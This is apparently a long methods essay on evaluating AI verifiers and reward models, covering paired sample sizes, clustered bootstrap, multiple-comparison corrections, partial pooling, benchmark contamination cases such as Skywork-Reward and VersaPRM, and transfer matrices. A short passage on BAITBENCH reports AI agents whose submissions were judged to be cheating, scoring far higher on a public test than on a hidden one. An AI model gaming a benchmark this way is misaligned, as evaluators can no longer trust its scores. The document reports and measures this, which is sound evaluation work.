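*AutoVerifier* shows how much a paired comparison can help. On the 2,000 items of VerifyBench, accuracy was 96.20% without the coded rules (95% interval 95.27% to 96.95%) and 96.75% with them (95.88% to 97.44%). These intervals overlap heavily, but the rules changed the result on only 11 items and improved it every time. The paired interval for the gain is 0.23 to 0.87 points, while an unpaired one would be about −0.6 to 1.7. This case is unusually favourable to pairing because both versions use the same language model and prompt whenever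 the rules don't apply.

Two separately trained verifiers disagree more often. Let $d$ be the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right, and $\delta$ the true gain. The number of questions needed to detect the gain 80% of the time, in a test at the 5% level, is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

This is a special case of Miller's sample-size formula, with one result per question. If the verifiers differ on 15% of questions and the true gain is three points, only the better verifier is correct on 9% of questions and only the other is correct on 6%. Detecting that gain takes about 1,300 questions with a paired analysis, compared with about 4,100 for an unpaired analysis at around 36% accuracy.

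| Questions | Smallest gain detectable 80% of the time, if verifiers differ on 15% of questions |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8.6 points |
| 500 | 4.8 points |
| 1,300 | 3.0 points |
| 2,100 | 2.4 points |

A test with 14 domains of 150 questions can detect an overall gain of about two and a half points, but within one domain it will usually miss a gain of less than eight points. For example, a true gain of three points would produce about 13 wins and nine losses on 150 law questions. Even with no true gain, at least 13 of those 22 would be wins about a quarter of the time.

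"No significant difference in law" is therefore weak evidence that two verifiers are equally good there. Even if the measured difference on 150 questions is zero, the interval still includes a loss of six points. To claim that a verifier does no harm in law, the evaluator should set the largest acceptable loss in advance and show that the interval excludes any larger loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, fixing its equivalence bounds before the test.

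### Why more candidates don't replace more questions

Sampling is cheap and good questions are expensive, so it's tempting to use 150 questions and sample each one many times. Suppose the evaluator repeats the whole procedure $K$ times per question, drawing new candidates each time, and averages the results. Miller splits the variance of the final score into two parts:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{question}} + \frac{V_{\text{sampling}}}{K}\right).$$

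$V_{\text{question}}$ is the variance from differences between questions, and $V_{\text{sampling}}$ is the variance from randomness in the results on a given question. Repeated sampling reduces only the contribution of $V_{\text{sampling}}$. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so $V_{\text{question}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{sampling}}$ is 1/6. Sampling each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, but even unlimited sampling can't reduce it by more than two thirds. Unlimited sampling on 150 questions would therefore give the same variance as sampling 450 questions once each.

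Repeats can help more in paired comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that sampling noise was usually larger than question noise. On MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. If it were exactly half for two verifiers, unlimited repeats would reduce the smallest detectable gain on 150 questions from 8.6 points to about four. However, Wang measured how well models answer questions, and verifiers choosing from a shared pool of candidates may behave differently.

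Best-of-64 is a different procedure from Best-of-16, often with a different true accuracy, so raising N does not repeat the same measurement. An evaluator can measure Best-of-16 more precisely by drawing several separate pools of 16 candidates per question and averaging the results.

The same mistake can appear in the error bars. If a verifier judges 32 candidates for each of 150 questions, the evaluator has 4,800 verdicts. But a verifier that misunderstands a question will probably misjudge many of its candidates. If verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 4,800 verdicts give about as much precision as 470 independent ones, and the usual formula gives a standard error 3.2 times too small. Miller found nearly the same ratio, 3.05, on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. On two other tests the ratios were 1.10 and 1.88.

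The evaluator can avoid this by grouping the errors by question, for example with a bootstrap:

1. Within each domain, draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep all the candidates for each drawn question together, along with both verifiers' scores.
3. Recalculate the domain scores, the average and the difference between verifiers.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

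*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of items, and a hierarchical version, which also resamples the items within each group and gives more conservative intervals. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling only the repeated runs greatly understates the uncertainty. Law questions that share one case description aren't independent, so the evaluator should resample them together.

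### Training runs are a separate source of variation

All these intervals describe particular trained verifiers. Showing that one training method is better than another also requires accounting for the training seed, the random number that sets things like the order of the training examples. Retraining the same verifier with a new seed gives a somewhat different model.

Adding questions averages out sampling noise, which is independent from one question to the next, but it doesn't average out the effect of the training seed. Wang points out that a seed can shift results on many questions together. Wang also found that the size of this effect depends on the benchmark. Pairs of models that differed only in their seed produced statistically significant differences more often than expected by chance on one benchmark, and less often on another.

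In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) trained language models on five logic domains, using five seeds for each configuration. They reported the spread between seeds separately from the bootstrap intervals over questions. For the fully trained models, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points across domains.

If the standard deviation across training seeds is two points, two verifiers trained with the same recipe would often differ by two or three points. With five runs of each method, the difference between the methods would still have a margin of error of about three points, however many questions the test had. An evaluator comparing two finished products can ignore seeds, because the buyer gets one particular model.

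### Testing fourteen domains at once

If a new verifier and an old one are equally good in every domain and the evaluator tests 14 independent domains at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or 51%. The chance of at least one false gain for the new verifier is still 30%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0036 in each domain. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) applies Holm's method to a family of twelve tests. Neither method requires the domains to be independent. But Bonferroni's stricter threshold raises the number of questions needed to detect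 the three-point gain from 1,300 to about 2,300 per domain.

A correction for multiple comparisons should count every comparison the evaluator looked at. Six verifiers make 15 pairs, so comparing every pair in 14 domains takes 210 tests, and about ten of them would come out significant by chance at the 5% level.

It also helps to check whether the true gains vary between domains before explaining why they do. If the true gain were three points in every domain, with 150 questions in each and disagreement on 15% of them, the 14 measured gains would still typically range from about −2 to +8 points. A reader could easily come up with reasons why law and biology differ, although the differences would be only noise.

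### Partial pooling for small domains

An evaluator can treat each domain separately, which gives noisy estimates, or assume one gain for all of them, which hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise. It uses a hierarchical model, which treats the true domain gains as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. In the simplest version, if the average gain is $m$, the true gains have standard deviation $\tau$, and a domain has measured gain $y$ with standard error $s$, the pooled estimate is

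$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y-m).$$

Suppose the average gain across domains is three points, $\tau$ is two points and the measured gain in law is ten points. The estimated gain in law is then 3.8 points with 50 law questions, 5.0 with 150 and 7.0 with 500, because the estimate is pulled closer to the average when a domain has fewer questions.

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) reports that analysing all data sets jointly reduces estimation error compared with analysing each one alone. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a joint model also makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. This is reasonable when the model fits and $\tau$ is estimated well, because the model pulls the extreme results that cause false findings toward the overall mean.

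The model adds little when domains are large. In the Claude example from Luettgau and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals calculated from the reported accuracies and sample sizes are almost identical to the model's. The paper describes the ordinary error bars as much narrower than the model's intervals, but those bars show one standard error, while the model's intervals cover 95%.

The main drawback of pooling is bias. If the verifier's true gain in law is ten points, the pooled estimate from 150 questions will average about five. Pooling will also make a real failure in one field look milder, which is dangerous if the evaluator is looking for the worst domain. The pooling model also assumes that nothing known in advance sets any domain apart. That is doubtful for a mathematics PRM, so an evaluator should probably pool the calculation-heavy subjects separately from the rest.

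*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that prior information is hard to turn into a distribution and that these models can be harder to compute than a bootstrap. The choice of prior matters most when there are few domains, because four domains, for example, provide little information about $\tau$.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that in an agent benchmark, a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than a clustered bootstrap's. But a hierarchical model steadies estimates by pulling them towards a common mean, even if that mean is wrong, so stable estimates may still be inaccurate. Evaluators should publish the raw scores next to the pooled ones.

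### A minimum reporting table

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and clusters, the standard errors and the paired differences. A multi-domain verifier test needs a few more entries. The examples below are invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions and independent groups, per domain | Law: 150 questions, 150 groups |
| Candidates per question and number of repeats | 16 candidates, 4 separate pools |
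| Score and 95% interval, per domain | Law: 39.3% ± 7.8 points |
| Paired difference from the baseline and its interval | Law: +3.3 points (−2.9 to +9.6) |
| Share of questions on which the methods differ | Law: 15.3% |
| Averages, with the weights and when the evaluator chose them | Equal weights, chosen before testing; size-weighted mean also given |
| Lowest domain score, with its interval | History: 31.3% ± 7.4 points |
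| Training runs and the spread between them | 5 runs, standard deviation 1.8 points |
| Number of comparisons and the correction | 14 tests, Holm |
| Pooled estimates, with the prior and the raw scores | Law: +3.1 points pooled, +3.3 raw |

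## Finding and preventing contamination

Error bars don't account for a verifier that has already seen the test questions. Contamination can be heavy in one domain and absent in another, so the evaluator has to look for it in each domain.

### How test material reaches a verifier

Contamination enters most directly through the verifier's own training data. Developers collect questions, have a model write solutions and label them, and some of the questions are also in the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including scraped benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, and developers who include test items on purpose. Paraphrased and translated test questions also count as contamination.

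A verifier can also be contaminated through its base model's pretraining data, which usually includes a large part of the web. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 2 report, which found that over 16% of MMLU questions were contaminated. MMLU-Pro reuses many MMLU questions. Wang and colleagues probably removed many memorised ones when they dropped the easiest questions to build MMLU-Pro, but the rest had also been public for years. *MMBench-Live* also cites controlled experiments in which even limited contamination inflated scores, especially those of larger models. A large verifier could therefore outscore a small one partly because it has memorised more of the test.

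Two datasets can share questions because they draw on the same source. Near-duplicates within a single dataset cause a similar problem. If two law questions differ only in the names of the parties, a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

Finally, the same generator may write both the training and the test solutions. The verifier has then learned that generator's style and typical mistakes, even though it hasn't seen the test questions. *VersaPRM* used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for both. The paper reports similar trends on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is reassuring, although the two models belong to the same family. Changing the generator can also change how verifiers rank. In Lee and colleagues' tests with 16 candidates per MMLU-Pro question, the generative PRM ranked last of four verifier types on solutions from Gemma-2-9B but second on solutions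 from Llama-3.1-70B. The generative ORM ranked first on both. These rankings use the minimum step score for the discriminative PRM.

### What a memorised answer does to the score

A reference-free verifier is supposed to work out whether a solution is right. If it has memorised that the answer is D, it can just check whether the solution ends with "the answer is (D)". It then works as a reference-based verifier, and its score doesn't measure how well it would judge a new question.

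Contamination can affect a PRM too, even though it scores every step. In *VersaPRM*'s data, the last step of each solution states the chosen option. Under the minimum rule, a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, so a PRM would rank the candidates perfectly if it gave low scores to last steps that state a wrong option and high scores to all other steps.

The text a generative verifier writes may not reveal contamination either, since a model can write a plausible check to fit a verdict it reached in some other way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared models' critiques of paired replies with human critiques. When the model chose the better reply, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without any known contamination. (Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both models' critiques by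 their similarity to the human ones, so some of these flaws may be valid points that the humans didn't make.) A more direct test is to replace a solution's intermediate steps, keep its final answer, and see whether the score changes.

Memorised answers can inflate a selection score considerably. Suppose the verifier has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of the questions, and always picks a right candidate for those if there is one. If $g$ is its true gain over majority voting, $h$ is the headroom, and the memorised questions are otherwise typical, then

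$$\text{measured gain} = (1-m)\,g + m\,h.$$

With a true gain of four points and headroom of 25, memorising 20% of the answers raises the measured gain to 8.2 points.

This formula treats the generator as uncontaminated. If the generator and the verifier share a base model that has memorised some answers, the generator will often get those questions right by itself. This also improves majority voting and leaves less room for the verifier to improve results. The inflation is probably worst when the test was in the training data of the verifier's base model but not in the generator's.

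### The Skywork-Reward case

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two discriminative reward models of the same name on about 82,000 pairs of chat replies. The larger model ranked first on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. The RewardBench team then told the developers that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test.

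The suspect prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had trained on the test prompts and reproduced them instead of writing new ones. If so, test material can get into a synthetic dataset without anyone copying it there.

Liu and colleagues checked the overlap with a script that looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, here between seven and 13. They then removed the flagged Magpie Ultra pairs and ran the script again. They also checked two other popular training sets:

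| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, after removal | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Removal cut the number of flagged training prompts by 92%, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match in the training data fell by only 32%. The second figure matters more to an evaluator because one remaining training prompt is enough to expose a test prompt.

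The retrained models scored slightly higher on average, with the larger one rising from 93.8 to 94.3 and the smaller one from 92.5 to 93.1. The larger model gained 2.0 points in reasoning but lost 1.5 on difficult chat prompts, although the paper says that scores rose in every category except ordinary chat. Retraining after removing every matched pair gave nearly identical results.

This result doesn't show that contamination is harmless. The overlap was in prompts, and the paper doesn't claim that RewardBench's replies or verdicts were in the training data. Llama wrote the replies in the Magpie pairs, and another reward model ranked them. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of those rankings conflicted with the preferences that RewardBench measures. If so, removing the pairs would raise the score whether or not the prompts overlapped. Training a verifier on test questions with correct labels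 could instead inflate its score.

The retrained models also differed from the originals in more than the overlap. The developers removed about 6% of the data, all from one source, and used a validation set to decide when to stop retraining. They report one retrained version of each model, and a new random seed alone could plausibly move the average by half a point.

A better experiment would remove an equal number of unflagged Magpie Ultra pairs from a second copy of the training set, train models on both versions with several seeds, and compare their scores separately on the matched and unmatched test prompts.

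### VersaPRM and LSR-Ben: the same questions twice

*VersaPRM* took both its 5,750 training questions and its test questions from MMLU-Pro, but kept the two sets separate. Sun and colleagues later tested VersaPRM on LSR-Ben, whose science questions also come from MMLU-Pro, and they describe no step to filter out VersaPRM's training questions.

The size of the overlap can be estimated because VersaPRM drew up to 500 training questions per subject at random, after sampling 150 for testing. MMLU-Pro has only 410 computer science questions, so at most 260 were available for training.

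| Subject | Questions in MMLU-Pro | Most VersaPRM could train on | Share of the subject | Solutions in LSR-Ben | Expected number on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 717 | 500 | 70% | 399 | 278 |
| Computer science | 410 | 260 | 63% | 400 | 254 |
| Chemistry | 1,132 | 500 | 44% | 391 | 173 |
| Physics | 1,299 | 500 | 38% | 392 | 151 |

These are upper estimates. Across all 14 subjects, the limits add up to 6,340 questions, about 10% more than the 5,750 that the developers used. Allowing for this, about half of LSR-Ben's science solutions probably answer questions from VersaPRM's training set. The estimate requires only that Sun and colleagues chose their questions without reference to VersaPRM's list, not that they chose them at random.

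Near-duplicates slightly increase the expected exposure. VersaPRM discarded 41 duplicates from its test sample, including 23 of the 150 biology questions. That number is surprisingly high if the search covered only the sample, because even if every biology question in MMLU-Pro had exactly one copy, a random 150 would contain only about 16 pairs on average. Either some questions have several copies or the matches were elsewhere in the dataset. If 15% of biology questions have one copy elsewhere, the expected exposure of LSR-Ben's biology questions rises from 70% to about 73%.

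The same figures show why a random split isn't enough. VersaPRM's training set could include 500 of the 567 biology questions outside the test sample. If each of the 23 discarded questions had one copy among those 567, about 20 copies would have been in the training set. Keeping the 23 questions would then have contaminated 13% of the biology test, even though it shared no question numbers with the training set.

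It is harder to tell how much the overlap helped VersaPRM on LSR-Ben. VersaPRM's training data included about 15 labelled solutions per question, enough to reveal the right answer. But LSR-Ben asks for the first wrong step, and flawed biology solutions average 14.4 steps, so knowing that the final answer is wrong does little to locate that step. LSR-Ben's solutions are also new to VersaPRM, because none of the 15 models that generated them wrote its training solutions. However, different models may still make the same mistakes on the same questions.

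Universal-PRM-7B, a mathematics PRM, is a useful comparison for VersaPRM because Sun and colleagues tuned both models' thresholds for each subdomain. VersaPRM leads by 20 points in biology, the subject with the largest estimated overlap, but trails in the other three sciences, including computer science, and is about a point behind on the science average. In the five logic subdomains, whose questions come from other datasets, VersaPRM leads by an average of 10.5 points.

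Question overlap therefore can't explain most of VersaPRM's overall lead, but it could explain part of the biology result. Both teams released their data, so anyone could match the questions and check whether VersaPRM's biology lead is smaller on questions it never trained on.

### Why contamination can pass for transfer

Suppose a mathematics verifier has a true gain of two points in both law and biology, with headroom of 20 points in each. If its base model has memorised 30% of the biology answers and none of the law answers, the measured gains are 7.4 points in biology and 2.0 in law. The evaluator would probably report that the verifier transfers to biology but not to law, and could easily explain the difference by saying that biology is closer to mathematics. Leaving biology out of the verifier's training data doesn't prevent this, because the memorised answers come from the base model.

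Some unevenness comes from how developers build datasets. A limit of 500 questions per subject includes most of the questions in a small subject but only a minority of those in a large one, as the table above shows. Duplicates also cluster in a few subjects, such as biology. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones written by specialists, so a domain with easier questions may be more exposed to contamination.

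The same rate of contamination can inflate measured gains more in some domains than in others. If a verifier has memorised 10% of the answers in each domain and its true gain is 2 points, its measured gain is 5.8 points in a domain with 40 points of headroom and 2.8 points in a domain with 10. Guessing inflates headroom on multiple-choice questions in hard subjects, so memorised answers can raise measured gains the most in those subjects.

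Near-duplicates also help a model more in some fields than in others. Changing a number in a physics question usually changes the answer, so having memorised the original answer hurts the model, whereas a law question keeps the same answer when a name changes.

One useful control is a second verifier with the same base model but different training. VersaPRM started from LlamaPRM800K, a mathematics PRM based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so both share the same pretraining. With weighted majority voting, LlamaPRM800K gained about one point over majority voting in both biology and law, while VersaPRM gained 4.6 points in biology and 7.9 in law. Memorised answers in the base model can't explain this difference unless the multi-domain training taught VersaPRM to use them better. That is possible, because an automatic labeller with access to the answer key produced its training labels.

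### Searching the training data

If the developer has released the training data, n-gram matching is an easy first check. It finds exact copies but misses rewordings. For example, "What can a buyer do if the delivered goods differ from the contract?" and "Which remedies are available to a purchaser who receives non-conforming goods?" mean the same thing but share no three consecutive words. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that string matching misses paraphrased test items, and that contamination can also come from datasets derived from a benchmark.

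Matching also produces false alarms. "Which of the following is not a" is seven words long and appears in exam questions in every subject. A longer minimum match reduces false alarms but also misses more copies that have been lightly edited. The evaluator should read a sample of the matches in each domain, since stock phrases are more common in some fields than in others.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives a good example of how to report such a search. A training prompt was flagged if it matched a test prompt exactly after normalisation, or if the two met an n-gram rule and shared a specific detail such as a title, named entity or source document. The search removed 27 of 12,999 prompts, all from one dataset. Of these, 12 matched one writing benchmark and 15 matched another. The paper reports the matching rule, the source of the removed prompts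 and the benchmarks affected, so readers can judge how much the search would have missed.

Comparing meaning instead of wording should catch more paraphrases. The usual method converts each question into a vector and searches for close pairs, which a person or a language model then reviews. This search needs its own similarity cut-off, and in a narrow field it will flag many different questions on the same topic.

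Once the evaluator has a list of suspect questions, the most useful step is to score the verifier with and without them. The verifier may score higher on the suspect questions because it memorised them or because they are easier. Scoring a second verifier that hasn't trained on them helps to separate the two explanations.

### Testing the model for signs of memorisation

Few developers publish their pretraining data, so researchers have tried to detect contamination from a model's behaviour. Many methods rely on the model assigning a higher probability to text it has seen before. According to a review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), no existing method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

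Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods on models they had contaminated themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean data plus half the questions from each of six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model. Average accuracy across the full benchmarks was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after training on the clean data alone.

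At that point, three of the methods that need no outside reference model separated seen questions from unseen ones fairly well, with an average AUROC of about 0.73. A fourth, which assumes access to data like the training set, reached 0.89.

The team then continued with reinforcement learning on clean questions. This hid much of the evidence of contamination, as AUROC fell for every detection method and kept falling as training went on. But a good part of the inflation in accuracy remained. The contaminated model was still five points more accurate than one trained on clean data in both stages, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the advantage was 6.3 points.

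In a second experiment, the team took models that already reasoned well and, as the last stage of training, trained them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Most detection methods then did little better than chance. The contaminated models were more confident on unseen questions of the same kind as well as on the ones they had trained on, which removed the contrast the methods rely on.

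These experiments used models that answer questions, so the figures may not carry over to verifiers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that reinforcement learning has become a mainstream way to train generative verifiers, so the problem probably affects them too. Methods based on word probabilities also can't be applied directly to a discriminative verifier such as Skywork-Reward, only to its base model, because it replaces the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a score. A positive result from a detection method is a good reason to investigate, but a negative one is weak evidence that the verifier is uncontaminated.

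### New, altered and private questions

**New questions.** Questions published after the base model's training cutoff can't have been in its pretraining. Pan and colleagues describe a coding benchmark that keeps collecting problems from three competition websites and evaluates models by the problems' release dates. Questions for testing a verifier need to be newer than the base model's cutoff, the collection date of the verifier's training data, and the cutoffs of any models that wrote or labelled that data. Magpie Ultra illustrates why the cutoffs of those other models matter.

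New questions are easier to find in some domains than in others. Programming contests produce them every week, but a new history question may only reword an old one. In law and medicine, a truly new question may depend on a ruling or guideline issued after the verifier was trained, so a low score could reflect missing knowledge instead of poor judgement.

**Altered questions.** Changing the numbers in a mathematics question and recalculating the answer makes a memorised answer useless. An evaluator can't do this with a question about the causes of a war, and can only reword it or change the options. Part of MMLU-Pro consists of old MMLU questions with more wrong options added. This defeats a verifier that has memorised the letter of the right option, but not one that has memorised its text.

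A drop in a verifier's score after questions are altered suggests memorisation, but the altered versions may also be harder or less clear. The evaluator can check by making the same kind of alterations to questions known to be new. If the verifier loses eight points on the old questions and three on the new ones, only the five-point difference is evidence of memorisation. Altered questions can also become contaminated over time. Pan and colleagues note that a transformed version of RewardBench could eventually enter training data, like the original.

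Keeping the test questions private prevents developers from training on them directly. It doesn't help if the questions came from a public exam, and evaluating a model through a company's servers means sending the company the questions. Outsiders also can't check the labels, which is a serious drawback in fields where label errors are common.

Private tests also protect against leakage that can happen without access to the questions. Prasad and colleagues point out that repeatedly scoring against the same test set gradually reveals information about it. Liu and colleagues, for instance, compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores, and the top three were within 0.2 points of one another. Choosing the loss function with the highest test score makes that score a slight overestimate of its performance.

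*BAITBENCH* shows how large the effect can become. In one of its tasks, AI agents had to predict labels set by coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50% accuracy on average. Submissions judged to be cheating typically scored 25 percentage points higher on the public test than on a hidden one, compared with half a point for the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. A score on a hidden set is free of this kind of overfitting if the evaluator uses the set once, after the developer has made every choice.

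Some easier precautions help a little. Test authors can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. This works only if developers do the filtering and copies of the questions keep the string. Huo and colleagues excluded reward models known to have been trained on data similar to their test. They also took test items from the original validation splits, which developers usually leave out of training, but neither step addresses contamination in the base model.

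A practical approach for most evaluators is to search the available training data, add a modest set of new questions in each domain, and keep part of that set private until the final test. With 50 new questions per domain, the margin of error is 13 points for a verifier that is right about 70% of the time. A set of that size can reveal heavy memorisation, but not scores inflated by a few points.

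### A provenance table for each domain

The evaluator can record the checks in a table, filled in once for each verifier and domain. Here it is completed for VersaPRM on LSR-Ben's biology questions:

| Entry | VersaPRM on LSR-Ben biology |
|---|---|
| Source of the test questions | MMLU-Pro, public since 2024 and partly built from the older MMLU |
| Verifier's training questions from the same source | Up to 500 of 717 |
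| Search for overlap, with the rule and number removed | None reported |
| Base model and its exposure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released after MMLU became public; exposure unknown |
| Near-duplicates | 23 of 150 in VersaPRM's own test sample; no count reported for LSR-Ben |
| Generators of the training solutions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Generators of the test solutions | 15 other models, two of them also Llama models |
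| Source of the labels | Training: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, shown the answer key. Test: human annotators |
| Choices made using test-domain labels | Threshold tuned on 40 solutions, then excluded from the test |
| Score on new or private questions | None reported |
| Score with and without overlapping questions | None reported |
| Status | Overlap very likely, effect unknown |

An evaluator should treat "none reported" as possible exposure. If contamination status differs between domains, the evaluator should repeat any comparison of their scores on clean questions from both before relying on it. A domain with known overlap can stay in the report, but its score shouldn't count as evidence of transfer.

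## Testing transfer from one domain to another

Even a perfectly clean test measures transfer only if the verifier's training data left out the test domain. Many results that researchers describe as generalisation don't meet this condition. Four designs are common, and they support different claims:

| Design | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from trained domains | Train on law and 13 other subjects, test on new law questions | The verifier does more than remember its training questions |
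| One domain left out | Train on the 13 other subjects, test on law | A mix of other fields prepares a verifier for law |
| One training domain | Train on mathematics only, test on law | Mathematics alone prepares a verifier for law |
| New dataset in a new format | Train on multiple-choice solutions, test on written legal advice | The verifier still works when the material and the task both change |

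Tests on new questions are the easiest to run, but they involve no transfer between domains. Leaving one domain out does test transfer, though the difficulty depends on what remains. Leaving out physics while keeping chemistry and engineering is a mild test. Training on a single domain shows most clearly where a transferred skill came from. (Lee and colleagues used this design with four types of verifier.)

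Testing on a new dataset in a new format comes closest to real use, but a low score is hard to interpret because several things change at once. Changing the task alone can make a large difference. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM to find planted errors in MedPRMBench, their medical test set. In flawed solutions to new medical questions, it caught 75.7% of the wrong steps and accepted 95.2% of the correct ones. They then used it to choose among 64 solutions per question on two medical exam datasets, with each of three generators. Weighted voting beat majority voting by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, and Best-of-N did worse than majority voting in five of the six cases. If the exam questions had been about law, an evaluator might have blamed the weak results on the change of field.

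### The transfer matrix and the transfer gap

A transfer matrix has a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. In this invented example, every verifier starts from the same base model and trains on 6,000 labelled solutions from one domain. Each entry is the gain over majority voting, in percentage points.

| Training domain | Tested on mathematics | Tested on law | Tested on medicine |
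|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Law | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Medicine | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| *No verifier training* | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The transfer gap for a domain is the score with that domain in training minus the score without it, at equal data size. If $M_{ij}$ is the score in domain $j$ after training on domain $i$, then

$$\text{gap from } i \text{ to } j = M_{jj} - M_{ij}.$$

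The gap from mathematics to law is 7.0 − 0.5, or 6.5 points, and the gap from medicine to law is 5.0 points.

The last row, outside the 3-by-3 matrix, shows the base model with no verifier training, and the gaps are hard to interpret without it. The mathematics verifier gains 1.5 points in medicine, but the base model gains just as much, so the mathematics data added nothing there. Medical training does help in law, where it adds 1.5 points to the base model's score, about 23% of the 6.5 points that law training adds.

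A small gap can also be misleading. If law training had raised the law score only to 0.6, the gap from mathematics would be 0.1 points, even though nothing had transferred. Comparing entries within a column is also safer than comparing them within a row, because headroom differs between test domains.

With several training domains, the evaluator compares a mix that includes law with an equally large mix that doesn't. Suppose training on 2,000 solutions each from law, mathematics and medicine gives a gain of 5.5 points in law, and training on 3,000 each from mathematics and medicine gives 1.5, a gap of 4.0 points. If the evaluator had instead deleted the law solutions and trained on the remaining 4,000, the gain in law might have been 1.0. The gap would then have been 4.5 points, with the extra half point due only to the smaller training set.

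Zheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison for types of error within medicine. They removed all 1,420 training questions whose flawed solution left out a safety check. As a control, they instead removed 1,420 other questions with similar sources, solution lengths, severity and numbers of errors. The verifier trained with the safety cases caught 20.2 percentage points more of the missed safety checks in the test. The same comparison gave a gap of 7.4 points for skipped prerequisites and −2.6 points for steps that contradict each other. The verifier apparently learned to spot contradictions from solutions with other errors, but it needed examples of missed safety checks.

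The overall score barely showed any of this. Keeping the safety cases raised it by 0.57 points, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed the 20-point gap. (Most flawed solutions contain more than one kind of error, so removing the safety cases also removed some examples of other errors.)

### VersaPRM and its control

*VersaPRM* is often cited as evidence that verifiers can generalise across fields. The table shows its results for weighted majority voting with 16 solutions per question. The last three columns give gains over majority voting, in percentage points.

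| Test domain | Majority voting | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Chemistry, physics, engineering, computer science | 56.75% | +1.55 | +1.52 | +4.47 |
| The nine other subjects | 56.69% | +0.40 | +0.86 | +3.31 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Health | 63.36% | +0.14 | +1.14 | +2.14 |
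| All 14 subjects | 57.15% | +1.02 | +1.01 | +4.07 |

The abstract of *VersaPRM* compares VersaPRM's gain of 7.9 points in law with a gain of 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The 7.9 comes from 16 solutions per question, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gained only 0.35 points with the same number. Math-Shepherd, a different mathematics PRM, gained 1.31 points in the same table, so the abstract probably names the wrong model. Using 0.35 instead of 1.3 makes VersaPRM's advantage in law larger. The abstract in the ICML 2025 proceedings repeats the 1.3 figure.

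VersaPRM gained more in law than in any other subject, but the largest of 14 noisy gains is probably an overestimate. The law gain equals 11 to 12 of the 145 questions. If the two methods disagree on 15% of questions, the 95% interval for the gain is about 2 to 14 points. The average gain across the nine subjects furthest from mathematics was 3.3 points.

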